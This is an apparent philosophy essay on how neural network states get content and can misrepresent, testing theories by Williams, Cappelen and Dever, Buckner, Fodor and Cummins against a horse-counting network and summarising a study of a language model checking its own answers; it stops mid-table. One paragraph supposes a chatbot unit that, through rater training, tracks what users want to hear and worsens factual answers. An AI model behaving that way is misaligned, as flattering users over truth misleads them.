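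Williams replies that intentions can indirectly give functions to a system's parts. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, whether or not anyone knows this. His example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams argues that the minerals have the function of forming the plates because that is how they help the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

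This is stronger than saying that the minerals happen to play a role. Philosophers also speak of "role functions", meaning whatever a part contributes to something the whole can do. If the horse unit began firing in response to tractors, its role function would have changed, but nothing would have gone wrong in that sense. On Williams's account, something would have gone wrong, because the system is supposed to count horses and the unit has stopped making its characteristic contribution. Williams's account, like Dretske's theory, treats misrepresentation as a failure to perform the function of carrying information.

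In the simplified network, only the horse unit affects the output. The unit's firings at 380 horses helped the farmer's count, and its firings at 85 cows made it less accurate. The unit therefore contributes by firing at horses, not by firing at horses or cows at night, so its 80 firings at cows at night are errors. We can conclude this without knowing whether the training set contained any cows at night.

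The Roman concrete example also raises a difficulty. Forming plates is only a means of withstanding the sea. By the same reasoning, the horse unit's function might be to respond to horse-like outlines, since that is how it helps the farmer count horses. If so, the unit performed its function when it responded to a cow with that outline in the dark. The fault would lie in relying on outlines at night, just as Roman concrete might crack under some new strain even though its minerals had formed perfect plates. Williams could reply that the later layers turn the unit's firing into the word "horse", which helps the farmer only if a horse is there. That reply seems reasonable, but it adopts Millikan's idea that a state's consumers fix its content, and it reopens her dispute with Neander about the frog.

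A unit has its function because of its characteristic contribution, but it can be wrong only if it keeps that function when it contributes nothing. So "characteristic" presumably means what the unit does most of the time, or what it does when the system succeeds. The horse unit meets both criteria. A unit broken since the farmer first switched the network on would meet neither, so its firings would be noise rather than errors. A historical theory, by contrast, can count even lifelong failure as malfunction, since it gives a heart that has never pumped properly the function of pumping.

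### What researchers want to explain

Williams thinks historical theories can account for malfunction and misrepresentation as well as his can. He prefers deployment functions because they suit the work of interpretability researchers, who want to predict how models will fail, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. To do this, researchers ask how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from the role training gave it.

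The two approaches differ on the network whose annotators labelled every cow at night "horse". On Williams's view, the unit's firings at those cows are errors, because the farmer wants to count horses. The annotators' labels led training to reward these firings, which explains the errors but doesn't make the firings correct. In the same way, a ruler with its marks in the wrong places gives wrong lengths even if the machine that printed it followed its instructions perfectly.

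Similarly, someone might use the word embedding trained on fairy tales to answer questions about zoology. If it usually helps because it carries information about animals, then its high score for "horse" with "eggs" can be an error about horses.

This is a good argument about which responses we should count as errors, but a weaker one about explanation in general. The unit fires at cows at night because of the annotators' labels, which are part of the training history. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as explaining how networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. The mechanism that leads from a photograph to the word "horse" is the same whatever the farmer wants, so the farmer's purpose explains why we call the result a failure but not how it happened.

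Deployment functions also leave out states that serve nobody's purpose. Suppose people rated a chatbot's answers during training, and one of its units came to track what the user wants to hear. The company deploys the chatbot to answer factual questions, and the unit only makes those answers worse. The unit therefore has no deployment function and, on this view, can't misrepresent anything. Yet a researcher trying to predict the chatbot's failures would want to know what the unit tracks, and to call it wrong when it mistakes a sceptic for a believer. A historical theory allows this, because training kept the unit because it tracked users' wishes. Williams could accept both kinds of function, but he would have to stop claiming that his should replace the historical kind.

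### Facts outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give a more general account of how facts outside an AI system could fix what it is about. They apply it to outputs and leave inner states for later work. In one of their examples, a few pieces of coloured tape on a stop sign, which would not mislead a person, make a network trained to recognise stop signs fail to recognise it. Cappelen and Dever point out that this is a misclassification only if the network is a stop sign detector. Its training ensured only that it tracks some complicated property that most of the stop signs in the training photographs had and most of the other things lacked. If the network is about that property, its classification of the taped sign may have been correct.

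Their remedy comes from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the person's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that someone who knows almost nothing about the physicist Richard Feynman can still refer to him by name, because a chain of speakers links their use of "Feynman" back to when his parents named him. Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of money. Examining a banknote's threads wouldn't explain why it is valuable, because its value depends on what people do with it.

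Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. They say the output is about credit risk because programmers trained the network on cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and scored it on how well it matched the labels. Training connects the output to a property roughly as naming a baby connects a name to a person.

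This would be another historical theory if the labels alone determined the content, but Cappelen and Dever also consider a role for intentions. They imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels past borrowers "high risk" if they defaulted, but mistakenly gives the label to three people, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. One rule says that the content is whatever property everyone with the label shares. That property is *high risk or one of A, B and C*, so the disjunction problem arises here too. Under a second rule, the content is the property Pat meant to mark, which is *high risk*. Applied to the horse unit, the second rule makes the firings at cows at night errors even when the annotators got every one of those labels wrong, because they meant to mark horses. This gives the farmer the desired verdict without appealing to the farmer's purposes.

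How people use the output can also affect its content. Suppose SmartCredit makes many overconfident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Two common scoring rules penalise such mistakes very differently. If the network gives a high-risk applicant a 0.001 probability of being high risk, instead of 0.01, the penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score but by 50 per cent under log loss. Cappelen and Dever imagine tying content to the simplest property on which the network scores well. The content might then be *high risk* under the Brier score and *bitcoin speculator or high risk* under log loss.

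Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories by asking which would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. A bank deciding whether to lend to Lucie, who doesn't speculate in bitcoin, does better with the content *high risk*, because the longer content isn't a good reason to refuse her a loan. The longer content might have advantages if the bank also had to decide about speculators. Cappelen and Dever accept that what a system is about can therefore vary with its interpreters' aims.

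Unlike a penalty for extra clauses, this rule gives a reason, independent of the researcher's taste, to prefer one content over another. But it may make interpreters too generous, because a false output gives us no knowledge and so the rule favours contents that make more outputs true. The rule still excludes the content *whatever makes it fire*, because we would learn almost nothing from an output with that content.

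Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for content in a network's computational details. That can't be right for inner states if Williams is correct about a network's parts. Facts outside the network may establish that it is supposed to detect stop signs, but someone has to look inside to find out which unit failed.

### One network with two purposes

Suppose the farmer gives a copy of the animal network to a neighbour, who uses it to warn drivers of large animals on the road after dark. A firing at a cow at night is useful to the neighbour. The 80 firings are therefore errors on the farm but correct on the road, although the weights and activations are identical. If the farmer and the neighbour both use the output of the same computer, a single firing is both correct and incorrect.

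The best reply is that the content of things people use normally depends on how they are used. A raised hand is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a classroom. A researcher who reports that a unit is wrong 105 times in 1,000 should therefore specify the use, by adding "when the farmer uses it to count horses". Specifying the use is easy for one farmer, but people use a large language model for so many things that one unit might have many different contents.

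Williams could try to reduce the number of contents by finding a contribution that the unit makes in every use. The horse unit helps both on the farm and on the road by responding to horse-like outlines. Its one content would then be horse-like outlines, but it would no longer be wrong about cows at night, even for the farmer. So in this example, he cannot keep both a constant content and the error.

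Users can choose a network's task, but they can't change its content just by deciding to, because they don't choose which of its parts contribute to that task. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer who decides that the light on the stop sign detector will indicate giraffes, but changes nothing in the code. If the programmer really uses it that way, Williams's definition seems to make it a very bad giraffe detector. But none of its units helps it detect giraffes, so none has the function of carrying information about them.

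### Whose mistake it is

If the horse unit is wrong only because a farmer wants to count horses, its error seems to derive from the farmer's purpose, much as the error in the false sentence in Petersen's Wikipedia example derives from writers and readers.

In a dialogue by Cappelen and Dever, a sceptical engineer called Alfred takes this view of a program that detects skin cancer. When it prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", Alfred first says that only the doctor is really saying anything, and then that the programmer is. A philosopher asks him to suppose that the programmer had made the same output print a message that the subject is guilty of murder. Alfred denies that this would make the program legal software, because its training made it a medical detector. So he has to admit that something other than the programmer's words determines what the program does. But his argument relies on training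 history, which Williams wanted to do without. Williams would have to say instead that the program is medical software because doctors use it to detect cancer.

A better defence separates the source of the standard from where the failure occurs. Drivers supply the standard for a fuel gauge, but when the needle sticks, the fault is in the gauge and a mechanic can find it. Likewise, the farmer supplies the standard for the network, but whether the horse unit or a later layer caused the miscount is a fact about the network. Unlike a sentence in an encyclopedia, which does nothing until someone reads it, the unit's firing changes the count before the farmer sees it.

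This defence still doesn't make the unit wrong by its own standard. The farmer's purpose is a thought about horses, so using it to explain the unit's content breaks Boghossian's rule against presupposing meaning. A theory of human thought could not do this, because our thoughts would then need someone else's purposes to give them content. For artefacts, it is no more circular than explaining a map's content by what the mapmaker meant.

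However, this view has the odd consequence that some errors are temporary. Suppose the farmer dies and the computer in the barn goes on counting. An ordinary animal network may still have the function of counting horses, because its engineers designed it to do that. But nobody designed the lucky network. If its functions came only from the farmer's use of it, its firings at cows stop being mistakes when that use ends, even though nothing in the network has changed.

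## Content fixed by the system's own detection of its errors

After the farmer died, the lucky network's counts could no longer be errors, because only the farmer had a use for the difference between a right count and a wrong one. Some philosophers want a standard of correctness that belongs to the system itself. On their view, a state can be wrong for a system only if the system can detect the error. A stuck fuel gauge doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in it responds when the driver discovers that the tank is empty.

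### Failed actions and conflicting signals

Mark Bickhard holds that any naturalistic theory of content must explain how a system can detect its own errors. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (Bickhard, 1993) argues that the standard theories are fundamentally incoherent and offers an alternative called interactivism, in which the most basic representations concern what a system can do next. For example, a cleaning robot might have an internal state that prepares it to roll forward another two metres. That state amounts to an anticipation that the way is clear. If the robot hits a glass door, its wheels stall and its own circuits can register the stall, so the robot can detect that the anticipation was false without anyone outside comparing it with the room.

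Bickhard thinks learning depends on errors of this kind. Without them a system has no basis for changing one state rather than another, so whatever it seems to learn must already have been in its design. The robot suggests a way round the old sceptical worry that we can only check representations against other representations, never against the world. The door stops the wheels whether or not the robot has any representation of doors.

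In *i err therefore i think* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2019), which introduces her book on the subject, Krystyna Bielecka objects that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan allow for error without explaining how a system could detect it. She proposes a model based on coherence, in which a system finds its errors by checking whether its states fit together.

A system can correct something else without being able to detect its own errors. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, discuss the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that reduces the steam to an engine as it speeds up. The governor corrects the engine's speed, but if its weights stick, it will hold the engine at the wrong speed and nothing in it will detect the fault. A more advanced controller could read the speed from two independent indicators. When these disagree, at least one is inaccurate, and the controller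 can act on that. In their chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, they argue that such checks give truth and falsity a causal role, because what the system does next depends on whether its state was accurate. The check can still miss errors, for example if frost jams both indicators at the same reading.

### Predict, compare, revise

Buckner uses error detection to work out a state's content. His theory applies to systems that predict their next sensory input, compare the prediction with what arrives, and revise their representations when the two differ. A state's content is whatever this process reliably makes the state track better over time. Bielecka and Miłkowski require only that the system can detect its error, while Buckner also requires a disposition to make the error less likely in future.

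His main illustration is Gluck and Myers's small neural network model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The network receives a stream of processed sensory signals and predicts the stream's next state. It then adjusts its weights to reduce the error, which is the difference between its prediction and the actual next state, so it needs no teacher to supply the answers. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it can't store every pattern separately. Patterns that lead to different outcomes become more distinct in this layer, much as claret and Burgundy came to taste different to William James after he practised predicting the labels. Patterns that lead to the same outcome tend to merge, which leaves more units free for other distinctions.

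Buckner pictures the possible groupings of features as a landscape with basins. Each basin is a grouping that keeps prediction errors low, and for animals it will often correspond to a natural kind, such as ducks, whose features reliably occur together. Once a representation is close enough to a basin, further revisions will very probably move it towards the bottom. The representation's content in a given environment is the property it is systematically likely to indicate better if properly functioning error-correction learning changes it at all.

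This explains how a state can be about apples while wax fruit still triggers it. A wax apple has the right shape and colour, so it triggers the state, along with predictions that the thing will smell of apple and taste sweet. When those predictions fail, the system gives less weight to shape and colour, or more to smell. Such revisions make the state respond more selectively to apples and less to wax, so on Buckner's theory it already meant *apple* when the wax set it off. The system needs no information about where its revisions lead, because it only compares the taste it predicted with the taste it got.

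Content no longer depends on a perfect past correlation, so a learner can make mistakes from the start. Buckner hopes this will let him escape the dilemma he found in Dretske.

### The horse unit at sunrise

The animal network of the earlier sections learned from labels. Buckner sets such networks aside, because whoever provides the labels must already know what a horse is, and that is the knowledge a theory of content is supposed to explain. So let the network instead watch a field through a camera and learn by predicting what the camera will show next. It has the same horse unit, which fires at 380 horses and at 80 cows at night. (We can ignore the 5 cows by day.)

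When the sun comes up, the camera shows whether each animal has a mane. As long as the unit responds to all 460 animals alike, and the network has no other information, its best prediction is a mane with probability 380/460, or about 0.83. The total squared error, counting a mane as 1 and no mane as 0, is then about 66, the lowest that any single probability can give. If the unit stops firing at the cows, the network can predict a mane exactly when the unit fires, and the total falls to zero. Learning will therefore tend to stop the unit from firing at cows. On Buckner's theory, the unit's content was *horse* all along, and its 80 firings at cows were errors.

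Suppose the camera works only at night, and horses and cows look and move alike in the dark. Confusing them never causes a wrong prediction, so no revision will separate the two animals, and the unit's content was not *horse*. This is why the definition includes the environment. It also means that if we put identical networks in a field with a sunrise and in a permanently dark barn, and showed both the same cow, only the network in the field would be making an error.

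The network might instead correct its predictions without changing how the horse unit responds. It might develop a second unit for cows, and a later layer might learn to ignore the horse unit whenever the cow unit also fires. The predictions would then be perfect, even though the horse unit still fired at cows. Buckner takes the representational vehicles to be clusters of activation patterns across the whole middle layer, and the pattern as a whole would have changed. A researcher who recorded only the horse unit would conclude that nothing had been revised.

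Buckner's main evidence that contents of this kind are useful to science comes from ravens. Ravens hide food more quickly when a rival is watching, but this could mean that they represent what the rival *sees* or merely the direction of its gaze. In an experiment published in 2016, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens later hid food near an open peephole, with recorded raven sounds behind it and no rival in view. They behaved as they did when a rival was watching, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that their state was about seeing even before they had learned about peepholes, though some remain unconvinced. One could test the camera network in a similar way by adding a microphone and checking whether neighing comes to activate the horse unit.

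A system's history matters less on this account than on Dretske's. The lucky network with random weights could have the same contents as the trained one if it had the same capacity to learn. But Buckner's definition requires *properly functioning* learning, and Hundertmark would ask what makes learning function properly, if not its design or its past.

### When the weights stop changing

Bielecka and Miłkowski observe that once engineers have frozen a network's weights, it often has no means of detecting discrepancies at all, since it stays the same however badly it performs. They allow that a network that keeps updating its weights could track its own accuracy.

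Buckner's clause "if it is revised at all" does not by itself show that a frozen network's horse unit still means *horse*. The unit would move towards horses if someone switched learning back on, but that disposition belongs to the network together with the separate program that calculates the error and adjusts the weights. A sugar cube in cling film, by contrast, is still soluble because of its own structure. Buckner also says that if an agent cannot improve even when shown its mistakes, we should not give its states contents beyond the best discriminations it can make. A frozen network on its own seems to be such an agent. If so, freezing the camera network before its first sunrise means that 80 responses count as correct instead of as errors, even though the responses are no better.

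Training on text is close to what Buckner describes, since the text supplies the word that the model should have predicted. But training detects only errors in predicting text, and only until it stops. It remains an open question whether anything else in a deployed system can correct its errors.

A language model can also correct a mistake within one conversation, without any change to its weights. It might call a cow in a dark photograph a horse, then say it is a cow when the user asks about the udder. It can do this because its later activations depend on the earlier part of the conversation. This might satisfy Bielecka and Miłkowski, if the later state responds to the inaccuracy of the earlier one. It doesn't satisfy Buckner, because the model hasn't learned from the mistake and will repeat it when shown the same photograph in a new conversation.

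Tools and sensors add evidence that the model didn't produce itself. The farmer could put a weighing platform at the gate and have a program compare its reading with the camera network's output, as in the example of the controller with two speed indicators. A language model that writes a program and runs it gets an error message if the program crashes. These checks are less likely to repeat a model's mistake than the model's review of its own output, because the platform, for example, isn't affected by darkness as the camera is. But they don't change how the unit responds to the next cow. Engineers could change the unit by retraining the network on the disagreements, but if they decide which output was right, they are again supplying the answers.

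### A language model checking its own answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model with fixed weights can detect its own errors. They used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model first answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and finally asked it to answer again. They always took the most probable next word, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

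They asked whether the model has a signal about its answers that is partly independent of the process that chose them. If its only signal were the probability it gave to the chosen words, that signal would always favour the answer it had just given. They looked for a second signal in the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, where the model has processed the question and the answer but has not yet reached the instruction to check the answer.

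Gemma got 75.5 per cent of the questions right on the first attempt and 79.2 per cent on the second. It accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones, so it detected about a third of its errors. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it rejected, and about a third of the new answers were right.

The researchers trained probes on the line-break activations and scored them by how often they would rank a random pair of cases correctly, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the wrong answers, the probability of the answer's words did not predict whether the model would reject them (0.48). The model's stated confidence did better (0.74), and the probe scored 0.96. The probe was much weaker at predicting which changed answers would turn out right, scoring 0.61 on the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. The model's outward signals did no better than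 chance on these. The result was clearer for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model tested on 3,500 questions, where the probe scored 0.77 and the outward signals 0.57. The main findings also held on MNLI, a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

To test whether the model uses this information, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on 1,000 questions. They replaced the input for the answer's words with averages, which almost destroyed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones: its score fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a standard scale where zero means no ability. They then restored the original activation at the line break alone, in layer 30 of 62, and the score rose to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the activation at the next position had no effect, although a probe could read much the same information there. Removing only the line-break activation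 did no harm, apparently because the last word of the answer also carries the signal. In the middle layers, removing both activations did more damage than removing only the last word's.

The line-break activation can therefore drive error detection, although the model can manage without it. It seems to track whether an answer is probably wrong, not whether a state inside the network is false. When given answers it had not produced, Gemma rejected them more reliably than its own mistakes, especially when they had nothing to do with the question. No earlier false state in the network had produced those answers, so the signal could not have been detecting one. Even with its own answers, the model was reading text and judging whether it fitted the question. If Gemma had answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the signal might show that "Sydney" was doubtful, but not whether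 a state with false content had produced the word or the model had guessed.

The most accurate probe was also trained to predict whether the model would accept the answer, not whether the answer was true. When Gemma accepts a wrong answer, the line-break signal usually favours that answer too. If the signal means something like *this answer fits the question*, it is itself a good candidate for misrepresentation, and Gemma has no further check on it in this experiment. A check can also depend on superficial cues. For example, *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi et al., 2025) reports that small models verify arithmetic by matching digits.

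### Frogs, illusions and changes of meaning

Many animals seem to misrepresent things without ever finding out. Fodor said that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever, while he and Macbeth, who is startled by what looks like a dagger, can recover from their mistakes. Buckner's motto is "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents," and he accepts the consequence that the frog's state has no forward-looking content.

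*Error detection is not necessary for representation* (*Mind & Language*) argues that requiring a system to detect its own errors is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that researchers posit to explain visual illusions. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, no matter how often we have pulled it out to check. If it looks bent because our visual system misrepresents it, the system is not correcting its own error.

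Buckner can reply that he is describing only one kind of content, and that the frog's state may have one of the simpler kinds he allows, which come from natural selection or basic conditioning. He can also reply that he assigns content to states of the whole agent, and a person can learn that the stick is straight. This second reply doesn't help much with the horse unit, which is only a part of a system. Bielecka and Miłkowski do extend error detection to parts. Their evidence is that people adjust their actions in response to signals that experimenters have masked from awareness, so some unconscious mechanism must be correcting its mistakes. But they deny that mere tracking is representation, so on their view a bacterium that follows a sugar gradient doesn't misrepresent anything.

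The objection from illusions seems to show that not *all* representation requires error detection, but it doesn't affect Buckner's more limited claim. Once he allows simpler contents, though, the frozen horse unit could have one too, perhaps from its training. It could then be wrong by that standard even though it will never learn from the mistake.

The error signal also seems to need a content of its own. To discover that the wax isn't sweet, a system needs a state that means *sweet*, and that state's content needs explaining too. If another error signal explains it, the same problem arises for that signal, and so on without end. Buckner stops the regress by having the system compare its predictions with simpler contents that evolution and conditioning have already provided. This works only if the older theories can explain the contents of taste and smell states, and it inherits those theories'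 disjunction problem.

We could try to explain the camera network without contents at this level, since subtracting one pixel value from another doesn't require either to mean anything. But the Watt governor also responds to physical differences, and Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that it represents anything. Buckner would have to say that the camera network differs because its revisions settle only when they match something stable in the field, such as the difference between horses and cows. That is plausible when the field alone determines what the camera shows next, but less plausible if someone is playing the camera a film.

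Revision may also change a state's content instead of revealing what it was. At the zoo, Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty". He says that she made a mistake because her concept already meant *cat*, since children like her reliably learn to tell the two apart. A critic could say that her concept covered both animals at the time and only later narrowed to cats. Buckner replies that not every revision is an improvement, since bad ones produce more prediction errors and don't last. He holds that a concept's content depends on which revision is overwhelmingly likely. He accepts that a concept could be midway between *cat* and *tiger* and split in two, or that a series of improbable revisions could give it a new content.

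Researchers can measure these likelihoods in networks, though not in children. A researcher could copy the camera network 100 times before its first sunrise, train each copy on the same field with the mornings in a different order, and count how many horse units stop firing at cows. If 97 did, there would be good reason to take *horse* as the content, while a result of 55 would leave the question unsettled. The critic could still insist that the 97 units had all changed their meaning in the same way. The unit's response to an outline is enough to explain why it fired at last night's cow, and the content *horse* adds only a prediction about how the unit will change. Buckner counts that prediction as part of what a theory of content should explain, but a network that will never be trained again has no such change to predict.

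## Content fixed by causal dependence or by structure

A frozen network no longer learns, but there are still facts about what it would do now if some part of it were different. Fodor's asymmetric dependency theory proposes that facts of this kind fix content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first version of the theory to *Psychosemantics* (1987) and a refined version to *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). The theory doesn't depend on what a state is for, so it applies to the lucky network with random weights as well as to a trained one.

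### Why the cow depends on the horse

Someone who calls a cow at night "horse" does so because the cow looks like the animals that person calls "horse". If the person stopped using the word for horses, the cow wouldn't prompt it either. But the person could buy a torch, stop confusing the two animals and go on using the word for horses. The cow's effect depends on the horse's effect, and not the reverse. Fodor used this asymmetry to pick out the cause that fixes the meaning. On his theory, a mental symbol means *horse* if:

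- it is a law that horses cause the symbol;
- anything else that causes the symbol, such as a cow at night, would no longer cause it if horses didn't;
- horses would still cause the symbol if the other thing didn't.

The dependence has to hold now, whatever happened during learning. A child might learn "horse" from a toy, and at that stage would never have used the word for a real horse if not for the toy. Years later, real horses would still prompt the word even if toys no longer did, so it means *horse* and not *toy horse*.

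On this theory, a symbol could turn out to mean *horse or cow at night* rather than *horse*. Cows at night would then still cause the symbol even if horses no longer did. Correlation can't distinguish the two contents, because it depends only on what has actually caused the symbol.

Cummins notes in *Covariance II* that Fodor assumed mental representations were language-like symbols. The horse unit isn't much like a word, but we can apply the three conditions to it because they concern only causes and effects.

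### Breaking the links in a network

A researcher can break one of these links in a network, whereas in people we can only imagine doing so. The researcher first changes the network so that the horse unit no longer fires at horses, and shows it cows at night. The researcher then restores the original weights, changes the network so that the unit no longer fires at cows at night, and shows it horses. If the response to cows disappears in the first test and the response to horses survives in the second, the unit means *horse* and its firings at cows at night are errors.

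The difficulty is that a researcher can stop the unit firing at horses in many ways. Suppose its input comes from earlier units that detect a horse-like outline. Both a horse and a cow in the dark activate these detectors. If the researcher switches them off, the horse unit fires at neither animal. Changing later weights can't stop it firing at only one of the animals either, since both produce the same input to it. Each response depends on the other, so neither *horse* nor *cow at night* meets Fodor's conditions.

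But *horse's outline* does meet them. If outlines stopped activating the unit, horses and cows would stop too. If horses changed shape, a cardboard cut-out with the old outline would still activate it. If the unit therefore means *horse's outline*, it made no error when it fired at cows in the dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Fodor discussed this problem, in which his theory might make a symbol refer to some stage between the animal and the symbol, such as the image on the retina. A defender could reply that horses normally activate a symbol by several routes, so no single stage is necessary.

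Suppose the unit also uses manes. It adds the outline signal to half the mane signal and fires if the total is at least 0.8. A horse gives both signals at strength 1, for a total of 1.5. A cow at night gives only the outline signal, for a total of 1. The researcher could break a link in many ways, so suppose they make the smallest change to the two weights that breaks it.

The unit stops firing at horses only if its weights add up to less than 0.8. The nearest such weights are just under 0.65 for outlines and 0.15 for manes, and with these the unit also stops firing at cows, because their total is only about 0.65. To stop the unit firing at cows, the researcher only has to reduce the outline weight to just under 0.8. The horse's total is then about 1.3, so the unit still fires at horses. This is the asymmetry Fodor described, and it makes the firings at cows errors.

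The same test gives an absurd result if we add a carousel horse with an enormous mane. Its mane signal has strength 2, so its total with the original weights is 2. The smallest change that silences the unit for the carousel horse brings the weights to just under 0.76 and 0.02, which also silences it for real horses, at 0.78. But after the change that silenced the unit for real horses, the carousel horse still scores 0.95, so the unit still fires. The unit's response to real horses now depends on its response to carousel horses, and not the reverse. By this test, the unit therefore means *carousel horse* and has been wrong every time it fired at a real horse.

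The smallest-change test favours whatever activates the unit most strongly, which may not be what the unit means. A defender of Fodor can reject that way of breaking the links, since his theory is about laws and not about distances between weights. But the defender then needs another way to break them, and a reason for choosing it other than that it gives the answer *horse*.

Causes that bypass the eyes are also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists LSD and well-placed microelectrodes among the things that might trigger a mental symbol for dogs. Similarly, a researcher can set the activation of a network's horse unit by hand. This activates the unit however it responds to horses, so the cause doesn't depend on horses and the second condition fails. We could count only causes that arrive through the network's input. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that there is a proper way to activate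 the unit, which is close to assuming that the unit has a function.

### Content and target

Other philosophers look for content in structure. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) starts with a theory of error rather than the disjunction problem. He treats error as a mismatch between a representation's content and its target (the blowing paper, in the example of the cat). He argues that different facts must fix the two, because if either determined the other, they would always match.

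His example is a conventional chess program that looks a few moves ahead. To evaluate a series of moves, it needs to represent the board as it would be afterwards. It builds a grid of the right kind but puts pieces on the wrong squares, so the grid depicts a different position, a stalemate, and the program rejects the moves. The position after those moves is the target, the position in the grid is the content, and the program has made an error because they differ.

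On Cummins's view, a representation gets its content from isomorphism, a pairing of its parts with the parts of something else that preserves the relations among them. On a good street map of Chicago, two lines cross where two streets cross. This match doesn't depend on what caused the map, so it would hold even if the printer had never heard of Chicago. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, explains that for Cummins a representation equally represents everything it is isomorphic to. It becomes correct or incorrect only when a system applies it to a target.

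The separation lets Cummins resist attempts to redescribe errors as correct behavior. Suppose a device adds 19, 18 and 25, carries 10 instead of 20, and gets 52 instead of 62. We could say that it misrepresented the carry, or that it flawlessly performed a different operation, which Cummins calls "shmadding". He concedes that there is little reason to prefer either description if the device does nothing else. The difference matters when a system reasons with what it represents. A detective may reason perfectly from false information and accuse the wrong person. If we treated the accusation as bad reasoning, we would look for the fault in the wrong place. Similarly, an engineer who attributed a later layer's mistake to the horse unit would repair the wrong weights.

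### Errors a network cannot avoid

In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins distinguishes forced from unforced representational errors. An error is forced if none of the states available to the system would have represented the target correctly, and unforced if a correct state was available but the system produced another one. Someone with no concept of a shrew may be forced to mistake one for a mouse, but a zoologist who makes the same mistake in a hurry could have identified the shrew correctly.

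A small robot's neural network, for example, might store the robot's compass heading in a single unit. The activation is 0 when the robot faces north, rises to 0.5 at south, and approaches 1 as the robot turns back towards north. Headings of 350 and 10 degrees are only 20 degrees apart, but their activations are 0.97 and 0.03, almost as different as they can be. The activation for 180 degrees is 0.5, so the unit places 10 degrees nearer to south than to 350 degrees. Because headings form a circle and the unit's activations form a line, any way of spreading the headings along that line will separate some neighbours, and the network will misrepresent how those headings are related.

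If the robot has a second unit, the two units can hold the sine and cosine of the heading, so that the pairs of activations lie on a circle. The pairs for 350 and 10 degrees are then 0.35 apart, compared with 1.99 for 10 and 180 degrees. If the robot faces 350 degrees while its units hold the pair for 320, the error is unforced, because the units could have held the pair for 350. Better processing could prevent this error, whereas the robot with one unit needed a new way of representing headings.

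Cummins argues that theories that base content on use can't allow forced errors, which are errors a system makes because it can't represent the target correctly. By "use" he means what a system applies a representation to. He includes causal and evolutionary theories because they identify content with the target on occasions of correct use, and a representation that is always wrong has no such occasions. Suppose human vision can build only Euclidean images, while the space around us is slightly curved. Then every image is slightly wrong. But a use theory implies that the images have always represented curved space, since people have never applied them to anything else.

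Cummins also objects that useful responses aren't always accurate. A field mouse that must decide quickly may do best to treat many crows as hawks, because false alarms do little harm and crows are common. Natural selection then favours a policy that produces false alarms, so he thinks selection can't be what makes them false. This seems unfair to Millikan's theory, on which the alarm means *hawk* because fleeing helped earlier mice only when there was a hawk. She thinks his criticisms of her misstate her position, but leaves the details to another reviewer.

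### A measure of misrepresentation

Cummins wants accuracy to be graded, so that the robot's 30-degree error counts as worse than a 5-degree error. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, offer a way to measure accuracy in systems that predict their own sensory input. Such a system has a generative model of how hidden causes produce that input. They hold that the model as a whole represents the world by sharing its causal structure, and that each part gets its content from its place in the model.

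Suppose a camera in a dark field picks up a horse-like outline. Under the network's generative model, 60 per cent of the animals there are horses and the rest are cows, and a horse produces such an outline with probability 0.9 and a cow with probability 0.15. The model therefore implies a 90 per cent chance that this animal is a horse, since (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.9. In fact, four in five animals in this field at night are cows, and in the dark they produce the outline as often as horses do, so only 20 per cent of such outlines come from horses.

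With two hypotheses the calculation is easy, but with millions it is often impractical. Many systems therefore use a second, quicker process that estimates the answer directly from the input. Kiefer and Hohwy compare this quick estimate, q, with the answer that the generative model implies, p. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

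KL(q‖p) = Σ q(i) ln(q(i)/p(i))

For each hypothesis, we take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and multiply it by the first probability, then add up the results. The total is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) usually differ.

KL(q‖p) measures misrepresentation by the system's own standards. For objective misrepresentation, Kiefer and Hohwy propose KL(p‖c), where c is the set of probabilities that the world's actual causal relations determine. The table gives three cases for the dark field, listing the probability of a horse first and of a cow second.

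| Quick estimate q | Own model p | Facts c | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 1.15 |
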